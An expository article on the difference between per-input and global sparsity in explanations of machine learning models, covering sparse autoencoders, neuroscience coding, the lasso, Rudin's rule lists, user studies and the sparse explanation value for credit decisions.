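# Per-input sparsity and global sparsity in explanations of neural networks

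## Two ways to count the parts of an explanation

An explanation of a neural network describes how the network turns its inputs into outputs, in terms of parts that a person can examine one at a time. It can be small because it uses only a few parts for each input, or because it has only a few parts in total. An explanation that uses twenty parts for any given sentence may still draw them from a list of several million. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that produces these explanations, call both kinds "sparse", and they disagree about which kind makes a network understandable.

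### Neurons and features

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and each position in the new list is a neuron. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input. The network computes it by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding the products and passing the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input. In language models, the neurons are in blocks called MLP layers, between blocks that carry information from one word to another.

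Explaining a network by writing down what each neuron stands for seemed to fail for many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and each concept has its own direction, a weighted mixture of neurons. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature. If there are more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so two features that are present at once interfere with each other slightly. Superposition works only if each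 feature is rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to remove superposition by training models in which few neurons fire at a time. Even in models with a single active neuron, the neurons still mixed concepts, because a neuron that mixes concepts can give a lower loss. Suppose that four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, that each calls for a different next word, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's word perfectly but can only narrow the next word to three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next word to two options, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. So even minimizing the number of active parts does not by itself give each part one meaning.

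The case against neurons has weakened in 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, and that ordinary design flaws in early image models caused most of the muddle. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This rate doesn't measure how many different concepts one neuron adds across all cases. In one of their examples, a neuron adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel writer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also defend neurons but accept that some are truly polysemantic. Whether neurons or features are the better parts is still open, but either kind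 can be counted.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most widely used way to find features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, called the dictionary.

The work goes in two steps. An encoder takes the vector of activations x and computes one number for each feature i in the dictionary:

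fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Wₑ is a matrix of weights, and b and bₑ are fixed offsets. The offset bₑ sets a threshold: a feature that matches x too weakly comes out below zero, and ReLU makes it exactly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from whatever is left:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the following sum small, averaged over a great many inputs:

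‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets its strength.

The penalty makes the problem solvable. Bricken and colleagues wanted more features than neurons, and a short list of numbers does not determine a longer one unless most of the longer list is zero. Thom, Rapp and Palm (2016) also point out, in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections*, that without a sparsity requirement, trivial dictionaries reproduce the data perfectly. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in whole steps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. The sum of the activations is a smooth substitute, but as Thom and colleagues note, it is hard to predict from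 λ how many features will end up active.

The formula adds a penalty for each feature that is active on an input, but none for the number of features in the dictionary, which the researcher chooses beforehand. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from one layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed work on a dictionary of 4,096. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features tend to replace one broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting.

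### A table of inputs and components

A component is any unit an explanation names, such as an input variable, rule, neuron, feature or weight. A table can represent the explanations of many inputs, with one row for each input and one column for each component. Each cell holds a number for how strongly that component contributes to the explanation of that input, or zero if it doesn't contribute.

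The per-input count, written L0, is the number of nonzero entries in a row. The total count is the number of columns with at least one nonzero entry, which is the number of different components the explanation uses over all inputs. An explanation has per-input sparsity if its per-input count is low, even if its total count is high, and global sparsity if its total count is low. For an SAE, the total count is the size of the dictionary minus any features that never fire.

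Some explanations of language models apply to a single input. An attribution graph, for instance, is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, so it should hold for every input where the behaviour occurs.

A short piece of arithmetic ties rows to columns. Call the share of inputs on which component j is active its firing frequency, pⱼ. With N inputs in the table, adding up all the nonzero cells by rows gives N times the average per-input count. Adding up the same cells by columns gives N times the sum of the firing frequencies. The two sums must agree, so

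average per-input count = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

An average of 50 active components per input can come from 50 components that are always on, 5,000 that are each on for 1% of inputs, or 5 million that are each on for one input in 100,000. The average therefore doesn't determine the total number of components used across all inputs. That total is at least the largest number active on any one input, and at most the sum of the numbers active on each input. If each of a million inputs has 50 active components, the total is between 50 and 50 million.

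The L0 count, which is the number of nonzero entries, gives an entry of 0.0001 the same weight as an entry of 10. Thom and colleagues call it a poor measure for this reason. An SAE with a ReLU produces exact zeros, but the neurons of many current language models almost never do, so a per-input count of neurons needs a cut-off. Tigges and colleagues chose theirs by ablation, which means switching components off to see what changes. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found neurons to be as sparse a set of components as SAE features.

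Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at one step. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so the largest model is sparser by share. But the number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold, and a person reading the explanation of one token would have to get through all of them.

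### A linear model, a tree and a lookup table

Suppose that three explanations each cover the same 1,000 inputs.

A linear model with five terms multiplies five input variables by five fixed numbers and adds the results. The model uses all five terms for any input in which no variable is zero, so the number of terms used for that input equals the total number in the model.

Another example is a balanced decision tree of depth 10. Each input starts at the top, goes left or right depending on the result of a yes-or-no test, and reaches an answer after ten tests. The number of tests doubles at each level, from one at the top to 512 on the tenth, for a total of 1,023. Every input goes through the top test, about half go through each test on the second level, and about one in 512 goes through each test on the tenth. The frequencies on each level add up to one, so over ten levels they add up to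 ten, which matches the formula.

The last is a lookup table, which stores each input with its answer. Each input uses exactly one entry, and the table has as many entries as there are inputs.

| Explanation | Components | Per-input count | Total count | Average firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | terms | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Decision tree | tests | 10 | 1,023 | about 1% |
| Lookup table | entries | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

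The lookup table is the simplest of the three by the per-input count, and the tree is the most complicated. The linear model has the lowest total count by a factor of 200, while the table and the tree have about the same total. Another 1,000 inputs would double the size of the lookup table but leave the linear model and the tree unchanged. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008), an encyclopedia article on how brains represent information, describes the same limit for local codes, in which each item has its own neuron. N neurons can then represent at most N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to another. Few people would say that a lookup table explains anything, even though its per-input count is the lowest possible.

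The totals also depend on what counts as a component, so a total means little unless its author states the unit. Suppose the inputs consist of ten yes-or-no variables and the tree tests the same variable everywhere on a given level. The tree still has 1,023 components if we count tests, but only ten if we count variables. Every input uses all ten variables, so by that count the tree looks much like the linear model. The tree is still complex, because it has 1,024 separate answers at the bottom, but a count of variables leaves those out.

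### Compact codes and sparse codes in neuroscience

Neuroscientists worked on this distinction long before SAEs existed. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) compares two ways a visual system could exploit the regularities of natural images. A compact code represents each image with fewer cells and as little error as possible, much as principal component analysis does. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of cells. Every cell is equally likely to respond over the whole class of images, but unlikely to respond to any single image. In terms of the table, compact coding removes columns, while sparse distributed coding uses all the columns but leaves most of each row empty.

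Field argued that the mammalian visual system represents each image with only a few of its many cells active. As evidence, Field measured kurtosis, which is high when a cell is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. On 55 natural scenes, kurtosis was highest for artificial filters tuned about as narrowly as the cells of the visual cortex.

Kurtosis in this sense describes one cell's responses over many images (a column), and the property it measures is called lifetime sparseness. Claims about sparse codes usually concern how many cells respond to one image (a row), which is called population sparseness. According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), earlier studies treated the two as interchangeable until Willmore and Tolhurst separated them in 2001. Willmore and Tolhurst found no correlation between lifetime kurtosis and population sparseness across several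 artificial codes. The filters that most resemble cortical cells had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Principal components, the standard example of a compact code, had the highest population sparseness.

Rows and columns must agree, as in the arithmetic above, when a cell counts simply as on or off. Foldiak and Endres point out that both averages are then the number of active entries divided by the size of the table. The equality can fail for measures such as kurtosis, which depends on the fourth power of each response. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, add that the averages also match if the cells fire independently of one another, which real neurons do not do. The gap is sometimes small in practice. In the recordings from awake monkeys in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes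 in the V1 superficial layer*, population sparseness was comparable to the lifetime values, and about 0.5% of cells responded at half their maximum or more to a typical image.

Neither of the neuroscientists' measures is a total count. Someone recording from a brain area doesn't choose how many cells it has, so they have little reason to ask whether there are too many. But an SAE's designer has to choose the number of columns, which makes it much harder to avoid asking how many there should be.

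### Units that fire rarely and units that never fire

The difference between rows and columns matters when training an autoencoder, because a training method can control one without controlling the other. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, criticised earlier methods that set a target firing frequency for each unit and penalised departures from it. This makes every unit fire rarely without ensuring that each input activates few units. Suppose there are 100 units, each of which fires on 10% of 1,000 inputs. An input activates ten units on average, but if all the units fire on the same 100 inputs, each of those inputs activates all 100 units and the other 900 inputs activate none.

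Makhzani and Frey's alternative is to compute all the activations, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero, so no input can have more than k active units. This doesn't control how many inputs each unit is active on. With k at 15, on a standard set of handwritten digit images, a few units came to represent whole groups of images early in training. Training adjusts only the units that are kept, so the others never improved and were never among the k largest. Makhzani and Frey called these units dead, and avoided the problem by starting with k at 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Bricken and colleagues also had dead features in their SAEs, which they checked for at intervals and reset to match data that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

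Dead units can make an explanation look sparse when it is not. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a sparse distributed representation, in which every unit is active for some input, from one that is sparse only because most of its units are dead. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which ten are always on and the rest never fire. Each input activates only 0.1% of the dictionary, but the explanation has ten components and uses all of them every time. The total count must therefore include only columns in use, and a researcher who reports the share of a dictionary that is active on each input should also report the share that ever fires.

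### Weights and the selection rule

Both counts differ from the number of nonzero weights, which people also call sparsity. The weights are the same for every input, and a network can have few nonzero weights and many active components, or the reverse. If 100 neurons each have a single connection to the layer below, the layer has only 100 nonzero weights, but all 100 neurons may be active on every input. In the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder and decoder each have 512 × 131,072 weights, about 67 million. The sparsity penalty acts on the activations and doesn't remove any weights. The number of nonzero weights is a total count of components only if the weights themselves are the components.

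Most of those weights are used to decide which features are active. Suppose 20 features are active on some input. Rebuilding the activations takes 20 directions of 512 numbers each, or 10,240 numbers, but finding out which 20 features are active takes the whole encoder. The selection rule is whatever makes this decision. The linear model doesn't need one because it always uses all its terms. In the tree, the answers to earlier tests determine which tests come later. The lookup table has a per-input count of 1, but that count leaves out the selection rule, which does nearly all the computation by finding the right entry.

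Anyone who wants a simple explanation therefore has to decide what to minimise. Some people think a model must have few parts overall, so that a person can learn them all and know what the model will do. Others think it is enough for each decision to involve few parts, however long the full list is, because people examine decisions one at a time. Some researchers would instead minimise the description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the whole explanation, including the dictionary, the selection rule and the active components for every input.

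## The view that a model must have few parts overall

### The lasso

Statisticians who want a model with few parts often use the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It fits linear models, in which each input variable has a fixed multiplier, called its coefficient. Ordinary fitting looks for the coefficients b₁, b₂, … that make the prediction error as small as possible, and it usually leaves every variable with a coefficient other than zero. The lasso minimises a different sum:

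prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃| + …)

The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero. Suppose a model has a single variable, its best coefficient without a penalty is a positive number a, and the error for a coefficient b is ½(b − a)². As b increases from zero, the error falls at a rate of a at first and more slowly after that, while the penalty rises at a constant rate of λ. If a is smaller than λ, the penalty always rises faster than the error falls, so b stays at zero. If a is larger, b stops at a − λ. With λ at 0.5, a coefficient of 0.3 becomes zero and a coefficient of 2 becomes 1.5. A penalty on the squared coefficient, ½λb², would shrink the same two coefficients to 0.2 and 1.33 but remove neither, because it rises very slowly near zero.

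An SAE's sparsity penalty has the same form as the lasso's, but it acts on activations, which change from input to input. The lasso's coefficients stay the same for every input, so a variable with a coefficient of zero drops out of every prediction. If the lasso keeps five of 200 variables, a person who learns what those five do has learned the whole model.

### Holding the whole model in mind

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the standard behind this preference simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton takes this to mean that the person could use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

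Lipton also noticed that the standard can mean two things for decision trees, because the number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than the number on any path through it. In the depth-10 tree described earlier, one prediction takes ten tests, but holding the whole tree in mind means remembering 1,023. Researchers still conflate the two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability as inspecting the entire model at once, but relies on a depth limit to achieve it for ordinary trees. A depth limit caps the length of each path, but the number of leaves, where the tree gives its answers, can still double with every level. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) reports both path length and the number of leaves. One change improved accuracy without lengthening the paths, but raised the average number of leaves from 9.5 to 16.

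"Reasonable" is vague, but human minds are limited enough that its possible meanings span only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore concluded that the classical models aren't always understandable. A linear model with enough terms, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Rudin's case for small models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that serve as their own explanations. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin thinks that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

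Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida, and the whole model fits in four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
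- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this one counts parts directly. That makes the search much harder, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

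Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share of surveys with an error is about 73% for 130 entries and 3% for the three that the rule list needs. But the rule list's advantage over COMPAS comes partly from being public. According to Rudin, the COMPAS documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it.

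Rudin argues that a small model can be as accurate as a large one because limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Some large models are also badly fitted. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare two decision trees for a standard test problem. An older algorithm that adds one test at a time produced a tree with 16 leaves, which got 69.4% of new cases right. A newer one that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size produced a tree with nine leaves, which got 73.2% right. Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

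A model can also have fewer parts because each part is more complicated. *Literati* (2026) describes trees in which each test can be more complicated than a single cut-off. On one dataset, such a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40, but its tests are harder to understand.

### What one short list gives the reader

Someone who knows the four lines above can work out the model's prediction for a person it has never seen. A 30-year-old with two prior offences matches none of the first three lines, so the model predicts no arrest. The list also includes the rule for choosing a line, which is to take the first that fits. A reader who had a thousand explanations of other people's predictions instead wouldn't know which of them applied to this person.

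The list also shows what the model never uses, including race and the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the charge too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. An explanation built separately from a model can include factors that the model ignores. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Because of this correlation, a model can treat racial groups differently even if race isn't on its list.

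A reader who can see all the rules can easily look for predictions that seem inconsistent. The model predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record or a 40-year-old with three prior offences. "Young and male" and "few prior offences" might each seem sensible as the explanation of a single case, but finding the conflict between them among 1,000 separate explanations could take up to 499,500 pairwise comparisons.

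### Experiments on the number of variables

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested some of these benefits in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models' predictions agreed on all but one apartment, so the conditions differed almost entirely in how the model was presented.

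The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Before each prediction appeared, participants with a model guessed what it would be. People who could see the two-variable model guessed best, and those who could see all eight coefficients guessed worst. The latter did worse even than people who saw no coefficients, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. So fewer terms helped people simulate the model when they could see the terms.

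Better guesses about the model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-variable model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-variable model did, although everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting the predictions.

To test whether people would catch errors, the researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced it badly. People who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who didn't, while the number of variables had no strong effect. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-variable model. The difference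 came back, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. If so, showing people a model's coefficients can make its errors harder to catch, even when there are only two coefficients.

The researchers could see from the coefficients that the models would overvalue bathrooms, and they chose the strange apartments for that reason. A short model therefore helped the people who studied it as a whole beforehand, which is the use Rudin has in mind, but it didn't help people who used it one apartment at a time to catch its mistakes.

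### Experiments on the length of rule sets

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from a problem that Lipton noticed: everyone would find a tree with five nodes easier to understand than one with 5,000, but it isn't clear whether designers should aim first for fewer nodes or for shorter paths.

They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one experiment, the sets had two, five or ten lines, and each line's answer had two or five terms. A second experiment defined one, three or five new concepts, each a combination of conditions, and used them in the rules. A third varied how often the same conditions came up. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing a fact about the alien would change the result. The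 table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took with each addition.

| Addition | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's answer | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, lines and terms in only one, and repetition in neither. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time.

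These results help in choosing between the total count and the per-input count. The number of lines is closest to a total count, because a reader can skim past lines that don't apply. The new concepts add to the per-input count, because every question required all of them. An extra line added less than a fifth as much time as an extra concept, which suggests that a long list takes little extra time to use if most of it can be skipped. But the longest list had ten lines, and a list of a million would be too long to skim.

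None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which cut the sample from 900 to 367. The people who remained could already do the tasks, so the experiment was unlikely to show that long rule sets cause mistakes.

### Later studies

No direct replication of either set of experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), found no evidence that the number of variables affects how well people pick the more accurate of two models.

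Newer studies mostly vary something other than size. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people predict the moves of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but it tested only one tree, so it could not compare model sizes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked made smaller errors on average, contrary to the apartment experiments, but the study reports this only as a descriptive trend. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman kept the model the same and changed its form. People relied more on a points score than on logically equivalent rules, and made more costly errors with it. When the points were no longer whole numbers, people treated the score much as they treated the rules. Two presentations of the same model can therefore lead to different decisions for reasons that counting its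 parts would not reveal.

The conflicting results are hard to reconcile because researchers seldom report how many variables their participants faced. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of the studies it compared did so.

### Networks with billions of parameters

No large language model is simulatable in the strict sense. Reading a billion parameters at one per second would take about 32 years without a break. Counting steps per prediction doesn't make an ordinary network simulatable either, because nearly all of its parameters take part in every prediction. Counting larger components instead of parameters helps a little, but even the dictionary for a single small layer can have more than 100,000 features.

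One response is to accept that such networks are not interpretable. Rudin calls deep networks typical black boxes, and suggests that the law could forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In 2018 Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but had worked largely with tables of data, where simple and complicated methods tend to perform about equally well. No short list of rules can write an essay or a computer program, so a language model has no small substitute. Lipton points out that people don't pass these tests of transparency either, and we rely on their decisions anyway.

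Researchers can try to make the network itself sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves fewer active connections in the blocks that carry information between words. In GPT-2, an early language model, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%, so an explanation of the sparser model is not an explanation of the original. Rudin would advise using the sparser model instead, but GPT-2 has more than 100 million parameters, and sparser connections don't make it small enough to hold in mind.

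The other response is that the criterion was made for tables and doesn't transfer to images. In a medical table, each column means something on its own, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes, while a single pixel means almost nothing. A model that classified photographs from a handful of pixels would be very sparse but no easier to understand. Supporters of sparsity raise this objection too. Rudin writes that sparsity in pixels "does not make sense", and Rudin and colleagues say that sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tables but generally isn't for natural images. For images, Rudin favours networks that are still large but compare parts of a picture with examples learned in training. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows.

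Dubova (2025) says that "parsimony" in science generally can mean that a model has few meaningful components or that it isn't flexible enough to fit just any data. Dubova also says that complex language models have offered scientific insights that traditional theories have not.

The second response is right that pixels are the wrong things to count, but a long list of better components still lacks the benefits of a short one. A reader with a million meaningful features can't check the whole list for conflicts, or predict a new case without knowing which features will be active. Rudin does recognize that a large set of logical rules can give a small explanation for each decision, and later helped develop the sparse explanation value, which measures how small that explanation is.

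## The view that few parts per decision are enough

Someone who is refused a loan needs the reasons for that refusal, not a description of the bank's whole model. The model may use 20 facts about every applicant, but if the refusal was due to a missing credit history, knowing what the model does with the other 19 won't help the applicant understand or contest the decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue from this in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that a limit on the size of the whole model may be too strict.

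Different decisions can depend on different variables, so a model with many variables may still have a short, true explanation for each decision. A lender could then use its most accurate model, whatever its size, and still give every applicant a short reason without anyone having to keep the whole model in mind. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) add in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that people subject to a model's decisions often have no access to the whole model anyway.

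### The sparse explanation value

Sun, Chen and colleagues measure the length of such a reason with the sparse explanation value (SEV). They compare the applicant with a reference, an imaginary person with typical values for someone the model would approve. The reference has the average of each numerical variable and the most common value of every other variable.

The method then mixes the two people, taking each variable's value from one or the other. With p variables there are 2ᵖ mixtures, which form the corners of a cube in p dimensions. A move along an edge of the cube swaps one variable, and the SEV is the smallest number of moves that reverses the prediction. It has two versions:

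- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts how many of the applicant's values it takes to turn an approval into a refusal.
- SEV⁻ starts from the applicant and counts how many of the reference's values it takes to turn the refusal into an approval.

In one of the paper's examples, the applicant rents, wants more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Suppose the model adds 2 points for renting, 4 for the large loan and 2 for stopping at high school, and predicts high risk above 3 points. (The paper gives no points, but these reproduce its answers.)

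| Values taken from the applicant | Points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | Low |
| Renting | 2 | Low |
| Large loan | 4 | High |
| High school | 2 | Low |
| Renting, large loan | 6 | High |
| Renting, high school | 4 | High |
| Large loan, high school | 6 | High |
| All three (the applicant) | 8 | High |

SEV⁺ is 1, because the large loan alone would make a typical person high-risk. SEV⁻ is 2, because the applicant stays high-risk after any single change. The bank could truthfully name the size of the loan as a reason for the refusal, but it would refuse the applicant again if they came back asking for less.

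SEV⁺ and SEV⁻ often differ. If an applicant has several problems that would each justify a refusal, SEV⁺ is 1 and SEV⁻ is higher, since fixing one problem leaves the others. If the model refuses only when several problems occur together, SEV⁺ is higher and SEV⁻ is 1, since fixing any one of them reverses the refusal.

### How few variables ordinary models need

Sun and colleagues measured both values for models not trained to have short explanations, including a small neural network with two layers of 128 neurons. The table shows the network's averages on new cases.

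| Data | What the network predicts | Variables | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 7 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| German Credit | Default on a loan | 20 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.97 | 1.21 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 14 | 4.27 | 1.21 |
| FICO | Payment at least 90 days late | 23 | 1.01 | 2.83 |

Most of these numbers are low, even though the network can use every variable. The hospital and FICO data are exceptions. In the hospital data, it takes more than four of a patient's values to change a typical patient's prediction to death, but changing one value usually reverses the prediction. In the FICO data, one bad value is enough for a prediction of late payment, but reversing that prediction takes nearly three changes, or 3.58 for a model made of 200 small decision trees. High numbers are also slow to find, because the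 search tries each swap alone, then every pair, and so on. With 23 variables, there are 253 pairs but 100,947 sets of six.

Making the whole model smaller did little to shorten the explanations. On the Adult data, a linear model with 88% of its coefficients set to zero by a lasso penalty had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, compared with 2.30 for a similar model with almost no zero coefficients. Sun and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty for each case that a single swap could not explain. That model had an SEV⁺ of 1.00 and no zero coefficients.

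They describe the loss of accuracy from such training as negligible, which is fair for the Adult data but not for all the other datasets. On the FICO data, this training reduced the neural network's SEV⁻ from 2.83 to 1.52 and its accuracy from 72% to 67%.

### The choice of reference

The SEV depends heavily on the reference. Suppose a 21-year-old has three years of credit history and the reference has 15. Swapping in the 15 years may reverse the refusal, for an SEV⁻ of 1, but the changed application describes someone who has had credit since the age of six. Sun, Wang and Rudin therefore look for references that are close to the applicant and explanations that describe plausible people. They group the approved people into clusters and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference, or let the reference shift slightly. For decision trees, they use every leaf that gives an approval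 as a reference.

For one FICO applicant, the original reference and the nearest cluster each required three changes, and a shifted reference required two. All three versions improved the applicant's external risk score and reduced the share of available credit in use from 117% to between 9% and 22%. The version for decision trees required only one change, raising the share of accounts never overdue from 90% to 100%, and none of the other versions changed that variable. Part of the difference may come from the model, since the decision-tree version works only for trees, but an applicant who received all four explanations couldn't tell which one gave the real reason.

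The reference also limits what an explanation can reveal about the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, a method that can propose changes in any direction, on a model of reoffending. For a 23-year-old man with one juvenile crime and two prior offences, SEV⁻ changed the prediction to no new offence by reducing the prior offences to one. DiCE got the same prediction by raising the juvenile crimes to five. Sun and colleagues call this kind of answer nonsensical, and it would be bad advice, but it correctly describes how the model behaves, and anyone checking the model for faults would want to know about it. A method that only moves people towards a typical low-risk person is unlikely to find it.

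A lender may also want to keep age or sex out of explanations, because applicants can't change them. When Sun and colleagues excluded both from explanations of a linear model of reoffending, 34% of the cases had no explanation, because no change to the remaining variables reversed the prediction. Retraining reduced this to about 3%. They warn that leaving such variables out of explanations can hide a model's biases.

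### Models built to use few parts at a time

Designers can also build models that use few parts for each case from the start. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, gave each context its own short linear model. The designer divides the variables into two groups. Contextual variables z, such as time or place, go into a neural network, which produces a coefficient for each explanatory variable x. The prediction is then

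β₀(z) + x₁β₁(z) + x₂β₂(z) + …

The network's last step shrinks the coefficients as the ordinary lasso does, so the small ones become exactly zero. Training limits the average size of the coefficients over all the data, so the model can use many terms in one context and none in another.

Thompson and colleagues tested the contextual lasso on the energy use of a house in Belgium, with 25 explanatory variables, mostly temperatures and humidities in different rooms. The context was the month, the day of the week and the hour. The contextual lasso used 2.8 of the 25 variables on average, compared with 11.6 for the ordinary lasso, and had about half the error. It also predicted better than an ordinary neural network that used all the variables.

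Decision trees can also keep each explanation short. They are common in credit scoring, and according to *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees* (2023), people often interpret US and EU rules on explainable credit models as requiring decision trees. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) measures the length of an explanation by the number of different variables on a path instead of the number of tests. Several tests of one variable can be combined into a single range, such as "between −0.01 and 0.03".

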